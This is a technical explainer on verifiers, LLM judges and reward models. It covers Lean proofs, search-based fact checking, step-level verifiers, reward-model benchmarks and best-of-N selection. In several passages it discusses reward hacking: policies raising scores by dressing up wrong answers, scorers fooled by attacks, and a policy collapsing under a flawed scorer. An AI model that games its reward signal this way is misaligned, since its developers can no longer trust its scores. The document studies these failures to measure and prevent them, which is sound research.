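Other errors are harder to spot, such as a theorem whose assumptions contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a proof of the theorem is meaningless. An audit of five sets of Lean problems found 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them by machine proof. Some of the faulty statements had contradictory assumptions, which inflates a model's score, and others were impossible to prove as written, which lowers it.

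In autumn 2026, OpenAI published a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI says this establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem. It also published a version of the proof in Lean, which took 17 hours to write and check with the company's GPT-6 Astra model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

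A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem must involve an outside force. Statement C allows one if it is smooth. If the Lean version had allowed a rough force, the kernel could have accepted a proof of an easier theorem. Someone therefore has to compare the Lean statement and its definitions with the official wording, which is still much less work than checking the proof.

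OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on October 6, 2026, again with Lean code for some of the results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted the papers into 372 groups. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that results without a formal version may contain errors. Readers have to check a paper's whole argument unless it has a Lean proof, in which case they mainly need to check that the formal statement is the right one.

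The formal statement needs the most attention when a model writes it as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then looks for a proof. A separate program checks every step of the proof but cannot catch a mistranslated problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a different system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, and most of the errors probably came from the translation, since Lean's kernel is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof.

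### Checking claims by search

A long factual answer has no single correct result to compare it with, so most automatic fact checkers split it into separate claims, search for evidence on each one, and ask a language model whether the evidence supports the claim. "The museum opens at ten, closes on Mondays and is free on Sundays" becomes three claims. The checker can confirm all three and still miss that the museum is closed for repairs this month, because the answer never mentioned it. The checker also can't check a claim that it failed to extract from the answer.

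These systems accept far too many unsupported claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on two benchmarks. On the human-labelled benchmark, they marked 36.3% to 65.6% of unsupported claims as supported. The paper's own checker, which groups related claims and reuses what it finds, wrongly accepted 35.9%. It used about three searches per answer, while the system that searched most used about 107.

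Search did not guarantee a better result. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42.1% of the unsupported claims on the same benchmark, a smaller share than four of the five search systems did. On the other benchmark it accepted 68.8%, more than any of them. The search systems may have used weaker models to read the evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. But citing web pages doesn't by itself make a checker reliable.

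### Judges that see the right answer

A language model can compare a response with a reference answer even when the wording is very different, and it does this much more accurately than it judges a response without a reference. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,000 responses to reasoning questions, half of them correct, with labels agreed by at least two people. The best model was right 95.8% of the time. Without the reference answers, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 74.0%.

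A common rule-based checker scored 83.6% on numerical answers but only 8.6% on answers in words. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%, so the researchers most likely counted answers the checker could not parse as errors. Either way, a rule written for mathematics is no use for answers in words, and a judge with a reference answer is an obvious replacement.

Judges are less accurate on responses that are hard to grade. Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best judge was 72.6% accurate on these. People had marked 70.9% of the responses as incorrect, so a judge that rejected every one would have done almost as well. The researchers observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better.

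The survey finds the same bias towards accepting answers. On the 500 competition problems mentioned earlier, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while the language model accepted a third of the wrong answers. There are exceptions, such as AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scorer that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs towards accepting or rejecting depends on what it checks and who built it, so a developer has to measure both error rates and can't infer them from the type of verifier.

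Error rates on ordinary answers are also a poor guide to how a judge will handle answers designed to fool it. Against one set of attacks, average false positive rates rose to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Adding more judges gives limited help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, the votes of nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

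Shared mistakes are a particular problem when there is no reference and a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge whether the answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was and how convincing each one's errors were. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, since it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Checking is easier than solving only if the checker has new evidence, such as the result of substituting a solution back into an equation, and a medical image offers no equivalent test.

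### Verifiers trained on answers and on steps

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier using only final-answer labels, but it still helped a 6-billion-parameter model do slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The smaller model wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. They estimated that the gain was about the same as from making the model 30 times larger.

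Accuracy rose as the system sampled more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. With enough attempts, some wrong solution will have a feature that the verifier mistakes for a sign of correctness. The researchers also found that a large model with a small verifier did better than a small model with a large verifier. They took this as a hint that the verifier might be relying on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

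One remedy is to label the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind showed people a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. The team counted the steps before the mistake as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained one verifier on these labels and another on final answers alone, then used each to choose among 96 solutions per problem.

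On GSM8K, training the verifier on steps rather than final answers made little difference. With the step-trained verifier, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% for the answer-trained one. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% and 4.4% respectively contained a reasoning mistake, a gap well within the disagreement between raters. Surprisingly, the answer-trained verifier's scores matched the human step labels better than the labels it had been trained on. In school arithmetic, recognising sound steps may be easier to learn than working out the answer independently, but the researchers warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

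The best system in the study also used reinforcement learning. It cut final-answer errors from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%. When the system could decline to answer 30% of the questions, its error rate on the rest fell to 2.7%.

Step labels mattered more on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected 800,000 step labels for solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. Its verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results. A single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, but the score falls to 0.25 if one of them drops to 0.3. Multiplying also puts long solutions at a disadvantage, since 30 steps at 0.98 score only 0.55.

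The OpenAI team compared this verifier with one trained on final answers and with majority voting, which returns the most common answer. They used 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH and 100 per problem on a set of more recent exams.

| Test | Trained on steps | Trained on final answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
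| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

The verifier trained on final answers did worse than counting votes on three of the four exams, though the exams are small. A learned verifier may not be worth the effort on material it was not trained for.

The two verifiers in the table were trained on different solutions. The human labelers had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier version of the verifier had rated highly, while the final-answer verifier was trained on a much larger and more ordinary sample. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using their large verifier in place of the human labelers and varying only the type of label. Step labels produced better verifiers at every dataset size, partly because some solutions with bad reasoning had been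 labeled correct based on their final answers. The difference from the DeepMind result is probably due to some combination of harder problems, a stronger underlying model and far more labels.

### What came after human step labels

Few teams can afford 800,000 human labels, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of these are wrong. Later methods mostly generate step labels automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces these methods back to Math-Shepherd, which stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times, and checks how often the final answer is correct. OmegaPRM uses tree search to do this at larger scale.

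Labels made this way measure something slightly different from correctness. If a model tends to correct a certain mistake later on, the step containing the mistake will still lead to right answers and get a good label. A correct step will get a bad label if it leads into a calculation that the model usually gets wrong. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

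Many newer verifiers also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) cites GenPRM as an early example and uses the approach to check whether each step of a search-based answer follows logically and has support in the retrieved text. General-purpose models have also become strong alternatives to trained verifiers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that trained step verifiers usually failed to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

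For training, most openly documented reasoning models now rely on rules or tests instead of a learned verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recommends checking individual steps the same way, arguing that a learned step verifier brings back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that rules had removed. But rules for steps can penalize valid solutions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) rewards a step if it matches a calculation in the published solution, so a valid solution that takes another route can earn less reward.

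### Following the reasoning or checking that it hangs together

A verifier trained on correctness labels may learn to recognise solutions that are internally consistent, because most correct solutions are. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They deleted the question, swapped it for a different one, altered its numbers or cut out parts of the solution, and recorded how much the reward models' scores changed.

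Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and it hardly affected how well the scorer chose answers. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.4% of problems without help. This rose to 67.4% when a scorer of the same size chose among 16 solutions. It was 67.2% when the scorer was not given the question, and 64.7% when it was given the wrong one.

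The researchers conclude that these scorers mainly assess coherence. The evidence for that is good, but it does not show that the scorers ignore the question. Changing the numbers in the question changed the scores a lot, particularly on GSM8K, so the scorers do compare question and solution when both are present. Solutions also tend to repeat the relevant facts from the question, so deleting it removes less information than it seems to. If most of the wrong solutions contained calculation errors, a scorer could catch them without knowing the question.

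Verifiers are vulnerable to solutions that misread the question. Answer A to the cookie problem is coherent throughout, and its error is visible only when it is compared with the words "two dozen" in the question. A developer can test for this weakness by pairing each question with a correct solution to a slightly different one. The scorers in this study had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

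### Matching the verifier to the task

In mathematics, rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so it is sensible to trust them when they accept and send only the answers they reject to a language model, along with the reference answer. This recovers many of the correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected, and the language model can wrongly accept only answers the checker has rejected. In other fields, the first check may be less precise, and a second check on the answers it accepts could be more useful.

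Nearly all the error rates above come from fixed sets of answers, and they can change when the answers do. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A team that upgrades its policy or moves to harder problems should measure its verifier's error rates again.

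| Task | Suitable verifier | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short final answer | Answer matching, with a judge to review rejections | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Questions with a known answer in words | Language model judge with the reference answer | Wrong answers that closely resemble the reference |
| Programs | Tests, with a manual check of some disputed cases | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tested |
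| Theorems | Lean proof, with an expert reading the formal statement | A statement that differs from what was meant |
| Long factual answers | Claim-by-claim search, with people checking a sample of accepted claims | Omissions, and unsupported claims that sound plausible |
| Worked solutions where each step matters | Step-trained verifier or a prompted critic | Coherent solutions to a misread question |
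| Expert questions with no reference answer | A judge from a different model family, with expert review | Errors that the judge and the policy share |

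## Testing whether a scorer can tell right from wrong

A preference model returns a score rather than a judgment of right or wrong, so testers can't count its false positives directly. Instead, they usually give it pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and record how often the right one gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The meaning of a higher figure depends on who wrote the answers, how the testers decided which was right, and whether the right answer was also better written. The main public benchmarks differ on these points, so the same scorer can do well on one and poorly on another.

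### Human votes beside answer keys

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests scorers separately against human votes and against gold labels. It uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people compared answers from 20 language models. The correctness test uses five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instructions that software can check).

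The correctness test has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that one model wrote and a checker labeled right or wrong. The team dropped prompts that the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong. They drew five pairs of answers from each remaining prompt, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. Because the same model wrote both answers, a scorer can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

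| Scorer | Knowledge | Mathematics | Graduate science | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 as a judge | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
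| Always prefer the longer answer | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

The best scorer on average, Athene-RM-70B, picked the right answer in 69% of pairs, but in only 59% of those on graduate science, where no scorer did better than 63%. On code, eight of the 15 scorers scored between 49% and 54%.

The bottom row of the table makes the code results look even worse. The longer program was usually the wrong one, so always picking the shorter one would have been right about 69% of the time, and only one scorer beat that. The choice of prompt also had a large effect on the accuracy of LLM judges. With a different prompt, Claude 3.5's accuracy on mathematics fell from 86% to 63%.

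Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of human votes, and the best combination of LLM judges agreed with 68.6%. These figures are much closer to the best possible result than the 69% for correctness is to its own, because voters disagree with one another and no scorer can match all of them, whereas every correctness pair has one right answer.

Frick and colleagues then tested whether accuracy on human votes or accuracy on correctness better predicts the results of training. Nine reward models each ranked 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's rankings. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models without knowing which was which. Accuracy on human votes better predicted the resulting ratings. The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy on human votes in its weakest categories, which had a correlation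 of 0.80 with the ratings.

This is good evidence about how to please users, but weak evidence about correctness. Votes from one website predicted later votes on the same website, and the team did not measure whether the trained models gave more right answers. When they adjusted the ratings for style, the vote-based predictions became slightly weaker and the correctness-based ones did not change. The study used only nine reward models and one base model, so small differences between predictors are weak evidence that one is better.

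### When the wrong answer is better presented

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a reward model's scores for three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. An otherwise identical answer that wrongly says "entanglement" scored 4.47. A third answer, which makes the same mistake but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

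RM-Bench measures this effect on 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and the researchers used GPT-4o to produce three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. In three the styles match ("normal"), in three the right answer has the richer style ("easy"), and in three the wrong answer does ("hard").

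| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The 2024 leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs. Guessing would get about 50%. The model did much worse because it consistently gave higher scores to wrong answers that were longer or better formatted.

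The last two rows have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM-Qwen2-7B does badly when the wrong answer is more elaborate, while SOLAR does worst when the right answer is more elaborate. The averages don't show that SOLAR would be a much better choice for a developer whose policy tends to write long, polished mistakes.

### One right answer in four

RewardBench 2 gives four answers for most prompts, only one of them right, so random guessing on those prompts is correct 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six categories. About 70% were real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, which reduces the risk that a scorer has trained on them.

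A score on RewardBench 2, where a scorer must pick the right answer out of four, is not comparable with a score on PPE, which uses pairs. Suppose a scorer ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the right answer out of four about 73% of the time (0.9³). The true figure would probably be higher, because an answer that beats one rival is more likely to beat the others. Even so, 73% on RewardBench 2 is a much better result than 73% on PPE.

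The Ties category covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The scorer should put every right answer above every wrong one. It should also separate right from wrong by more than it separates the right answers from each other. Suppose it gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0. The gap between green and brown is 1.6 and the gap between red and green is only 0.4, so it passes both tests. With scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the order is still correct, but the gap between red and green is 3.0 and the gap between green and brown is only 0.5, so it fails the second test. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green."

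JudgeBench also tests whether a scorer can identify correct answers, with separate results for areas such as knowledge and reasoning. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) lists results for nine reward models that reason before giving a verdict. Their accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 69.5% on knowledge and from 49.7% to 79.9% on reasoning. RRM-32B scored highest on both.

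### How far scores have risen

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) compares scorers on all four benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest, with 75.1% on PPE's correctness test, 70.6% on PPE's human votes, 82.6% on RM-Bench, 73.4% on JudgeBench and 78.2% on RewardBench 2.

The rise from 69% to 75.1% on PPE's correctness test closes about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, and the rise from 70.1% to 82.6% on RM-Bench closes about two-fifths. The RM-Bench comparison is rough because the two papers report different results for some of the same models (68.3% and 72.1% for InternLM2-20B, for example). The newer paper also gives only the overall average. A scorer could average 82.6% while getting only 48% of the hard pairs right, so the average doesn't show how much of the style problem remains.

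The only closed models in the comparison are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Today's strongest models would probably be much better judges on mathematics and science, because a model that can solve a problem itself can usually tell which of two answers is right. The comparison is more useful as a guide to small trained scorers, which need little enough compute to run on millions of answers.

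### Why a high correlation can hide low accuracy

Approval and correctness may be hard to separate in practice. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on PPE, and the models' scores for predicting human votes correlated at 0.93 with their scores for identifying correct answers. If scorers that predict votes well also identify right answers, a developer might reasonably test only one of the two.

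Much of that correlation comes from three deliberately bad scorers, which the team trained on preference data with the labels reversed. The worst got 36.2% on votes and 40.0% on correctness. Recalculating from the published scores without these three gives a correlation of about 0.63. The two measures are still related, but loosely enough that a scorer could do well on votes and relatively poorly on correctness.

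Even a perfect correlation would not show that the scorers are accurate, because correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Subtracting 20 points from every correctness score would leave it unchanged. The example below uses invented scorers and 100 pairs of answers: 80 ordinary pairs and 20 hard ones in which the wrong answer is better written.

| Scorer | Human votes | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs | All correctness pairs |
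|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| B | 65% | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| C | 60% | 75% | 30% | 66% |

Each drop of 5 points on votes comes with a drop of 8 points on correctness, so the correlation is exactly 1. But all three scorers choose the wrong answer in 70% of hard pairs, so picking the one that best predicts votes doesn't lower that error rate. In the real data, the most accurate of the 17 scorers got 64.6% on PPE's correctness test. A developer can reasonably use accuracy on votes to shortlist scorers, but needs a correctness test to find out whether any of them is good enough.

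### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A scorer can also pick the right answer for a reason that will fail elsewhere. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied scorers that explain their verdicts. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reference judgment prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one. The scorer picks the same reply, but because it has a bulleted list. An accuracy test counts this as a success, although the scorer might have rated a bulleted list with no sympathy just as highly.

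The researchers measure what they call spurious correctness as the share of right verdicts whose explanations miss the main reason given in the reference. They compared two scorers with nearly equal accuracy. The RewardBench 2 figures here come from splitting each set of four answers into pairs, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
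| Spurious correctness on those pairs | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness on those votes | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues then used each scorer to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the scorer, the policy also kept improving on separate tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability. With RRM-32B, its performance on those tests collapsed. RRM-32B scored highest of the nine models on JudgeBench, so a good result on a correctness benchmark did not prevent the collapse.

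Across seven scorers, accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained policy's performance (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark), while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). The study's design exaggerates this difference. On one of the benchmarks, all seven accuracies fell between about 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to expect a strong correlation. The team had also trained two of the seven scorers specifically to give matching reasons.

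Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether the scorers' explanations matched them, which favours scorers that reason as Gemini does. Its rate of spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 was 1.7%. However, the researchers checked its judgments against those of human annotators, and GPT-5 with reasoning also had a low rate, 3.4%, so the measure isn't simply detecting Gemini's style. Even so, a scorer's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

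Training a scorer on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for picking the preferred answer, its accuracy on a set of human preferences rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness, where the verdict is right and the reasoning is wrong, rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Similarly, Liu and Wang found that training a system that writes grading criteria before judging to separate preferred answers from rejected ones made it more accurate, but its criteria agreed less with experts' criteria.

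A scorer can fail in training for reasons unrelated to how well it tells right from wrong. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, a scorer with 64.6% on PPE's correctness test raised the policy's average over nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5, while a scorer with 57.5% raised it to 60.2. Only the lower-scoring one was built on the same model as the policy. Other scorers built on a different model from the policy also gave poor results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model, using their own model as the base, instead of downloading the top scorer.

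### Labels from language models

Some benchmarks rely on language models to decide which answers are right. For the factuality category of RewardBench 2, GPT-4o labeled answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of cases in which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest.

Keeping only the questions on which two models agree removes many labeling errors, but not the ones they share. If both mislabel the same 5% of questions, a scorer that is always right will get at most 95%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the labelers can get 100%. Discarding the questions they disagree on also tends to remove the hardest ones, which are often the ones a developer most needs to know about.

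Many of the wrong answers came from models that the researchers had told to insert subtle mistakes. Scorers caught these more easily than mistakes that models made unprompted, so the factuality score probably overstates how well a scorer would do on ordinary output. Still, of the six category scores, the factuality score best predicted how well a scorer chose among 16 sampled answers on other tasks.

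PPE labels responses using answer keys, program tests and rules instead of LLM judges. These labels have the usual errors of such verifiers, and some multiple-choice answers are right only by luck. PPE drops prompts that a model almost always got wrong, partly to remove lucky guesses.

### A reward model that rated wrong solutions above the reference

Developers sometimes run a small test of their own before choosing a scorer. For *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025), Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues needed a reward model to help select mathematics training examples. They had several language models attempt the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Each candidate reward model then scored the generated solutions and the published reference solutions, and the team counted how often a wrong solution scored higher than the reference for the same problem.

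For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, this happened on more than 12% of all problems. That figure understates the failure because most of the generated solutions were right and could not have counted as errors. The table shows the recalculated results for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reward model | Wrong solutions above the reference, as a share of all problems | As a share of wrong solutions | Right solutions above the reference, as a share of right solutions |
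|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |

The original Skywork model scored two-thirds of the wrong solutions above a correct reference, but it also scored 97% of the right solutions above one. This suggests that its scores mainly favoured Llama's writing style over the terse style of the references. Because the comparison mixes style with correctness, it can't show how well the model separates right from wrong among solutions written in the same style.

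The updated version, v0.2, has less than half the original's error rate, but the table gives little evidence that it is better at recognising mistakes. It placed right solutions above the reference 17 points more often than wrong ones, while the original's gap was 30 points. The update may only have weakened the preference for Llama's style. Nemotron has a gap of 43 points and the lowest error rate, so the team's decision to use it looks sensible.

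Dokmeci and colleagues also limited the damage from a bad scorer. They first sorted solutions into right and wrong by other means, then used the reward model only to choose the highest-scoring solution from each group. A scoring mistake could produce a less useful training pair, but it could not make the wrong solution the preferred one.

### Running an audit

A better audit compares right and wrong answers that the same model gave to the same problem. The developer needs a source of gold labels for the steps below.

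1. Collect problems like those the scorer will face, and sample perhaps 16 answers to each from the policy in use, with its normal settings. Answers from other models are a poor substitute. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, and a different policy will also make different mistakes.

2. Label every answer with the best verifier available, and have a person check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones. Record the share of answers that are right for each problem.

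3. For each problem with at least one right and one wrong answer, choose one pair of similar length and formatting. Several pairs from one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than the same number of pairs from different problems.

4. Make two more versions of each pair, one with the right answer in the richer style and one with the wrong answer in the richer style. Check the labels again after any rewriting, since a rewrite can introduce or repair a mistake.

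5. Score the answers without revealing the labels, and decide in advance how to count ties. LLM judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 often give several the same rating. Run the rules "pick the longer answer" and "pick the shorter answer" on the same pairs for comparison.

6. Report results separately for matched styles, for right answers in the richer style and for wrong answers in the richer style. Split each by difficulty, for example into problems the policy gets right more than 75% of the time, 25% to 75%, and less than 25%.

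7. If the scorer explains its verdicts, read a sample of explanations for the pairs it got right, and note how many identify the actual mistake.

The number of pairs depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% confidence interval with a margin of $m$, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the scorer's true accuracy. The most demanding case is $p = 0.5$, and a margin of 5 percentage points then requires about 385 pairs. That number applies to every result the developer wants to report with that precision. If 385 pairs are split evenly into three levels of difficulty, the margin for each level is almost 9 points.

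Finding enough suitable problems can take work, because a strong policy gets many problems right every time. In one of Dokmeci and colleagues' datasets, about 30% of problems had two or three right solutions out of five. At that rate, 385 pairs would require about 1,270 problems. Sampling more answers to each problem reduces that number, since a pair needs only one right answer and one wrong one.

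The required accuracy depends on how the scorer will be used. Suppose an audit finds that a scorer is 85% accurate when the right and wrong answers are written in the same style, but 40% accurate when the wrong answer is better presented. The scorer might be useful for choosing among short answers in a fixed format. It would be a poor choice for training, because the policy could raise its score by making wrong answers look better. If the scorer must accept or reject single answers, the developer should measure false positives and false negatives instead.

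## Picking the best of many sampled answers

A model that gets a problem wrong on its first try may get it right on its tenth or its thousandth. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, therefore keeps rising as a system samples more. But the system returns only one answer, so a right answer among the samples helps only if the system selects it.

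### Coverage rises and selection stalls

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The team then tried three ways to pick one solution per problem: taking the most common final answer, taking the solution that a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples, and the largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

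The reward model was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a general scorer that the team chose for its high reasoning score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In the PPE tests, it scored the correct answer higher in only 71% of mathematics pairs. The plateau is therefore good evidence about high-ranking off-the-shelf scorers, but weaker evidence about verifiers trained for the task.

Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that had reached the right answer, to check whether the rare right answers were lucky guesses that no scorer could have recognised. The reasoning was correct in more than 90% of them, and in most of those for problems the model rarely solved. A better verifier would therefore have had correct reasoning to detect.

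Software tasks gave a much better result. With 250 attempts per problem instead of one, the share of real software bugs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed in SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% to 56%. But the benchmark's hidden tests, which a developer facing a new bug wouldn't have, were used both to pick the winning fix and to grade it, so any gain in coverage was automatically a gain in accuracy.

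Extra samples mostly add coverage on the hardest problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries under the formula above. Iyengar (2026) calculates from the same data in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On those problems, a selector has to find one right answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

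### How often an accepted answer is right

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of the sampled answers to a problem are right, then out of 1,000 samples the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Of the 135 answers it accepts, about 67% are right.

On a harder problem, where only 10 of 1,000 samples are right, the same verifier accepts 9 of the right answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 15% of the answers it accepts are right, although its error rates haven't changed.

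Sampling more doesn't fix this. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that returns one accepted answer at random and returns nothing if the verifier accepts none. Let $a$ be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of returning a right answer is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. For the harder problem, $a$ is 0.009 and $s$ is 0.0585.

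| Samples | Coverage | System returns something | System returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 7.0% |
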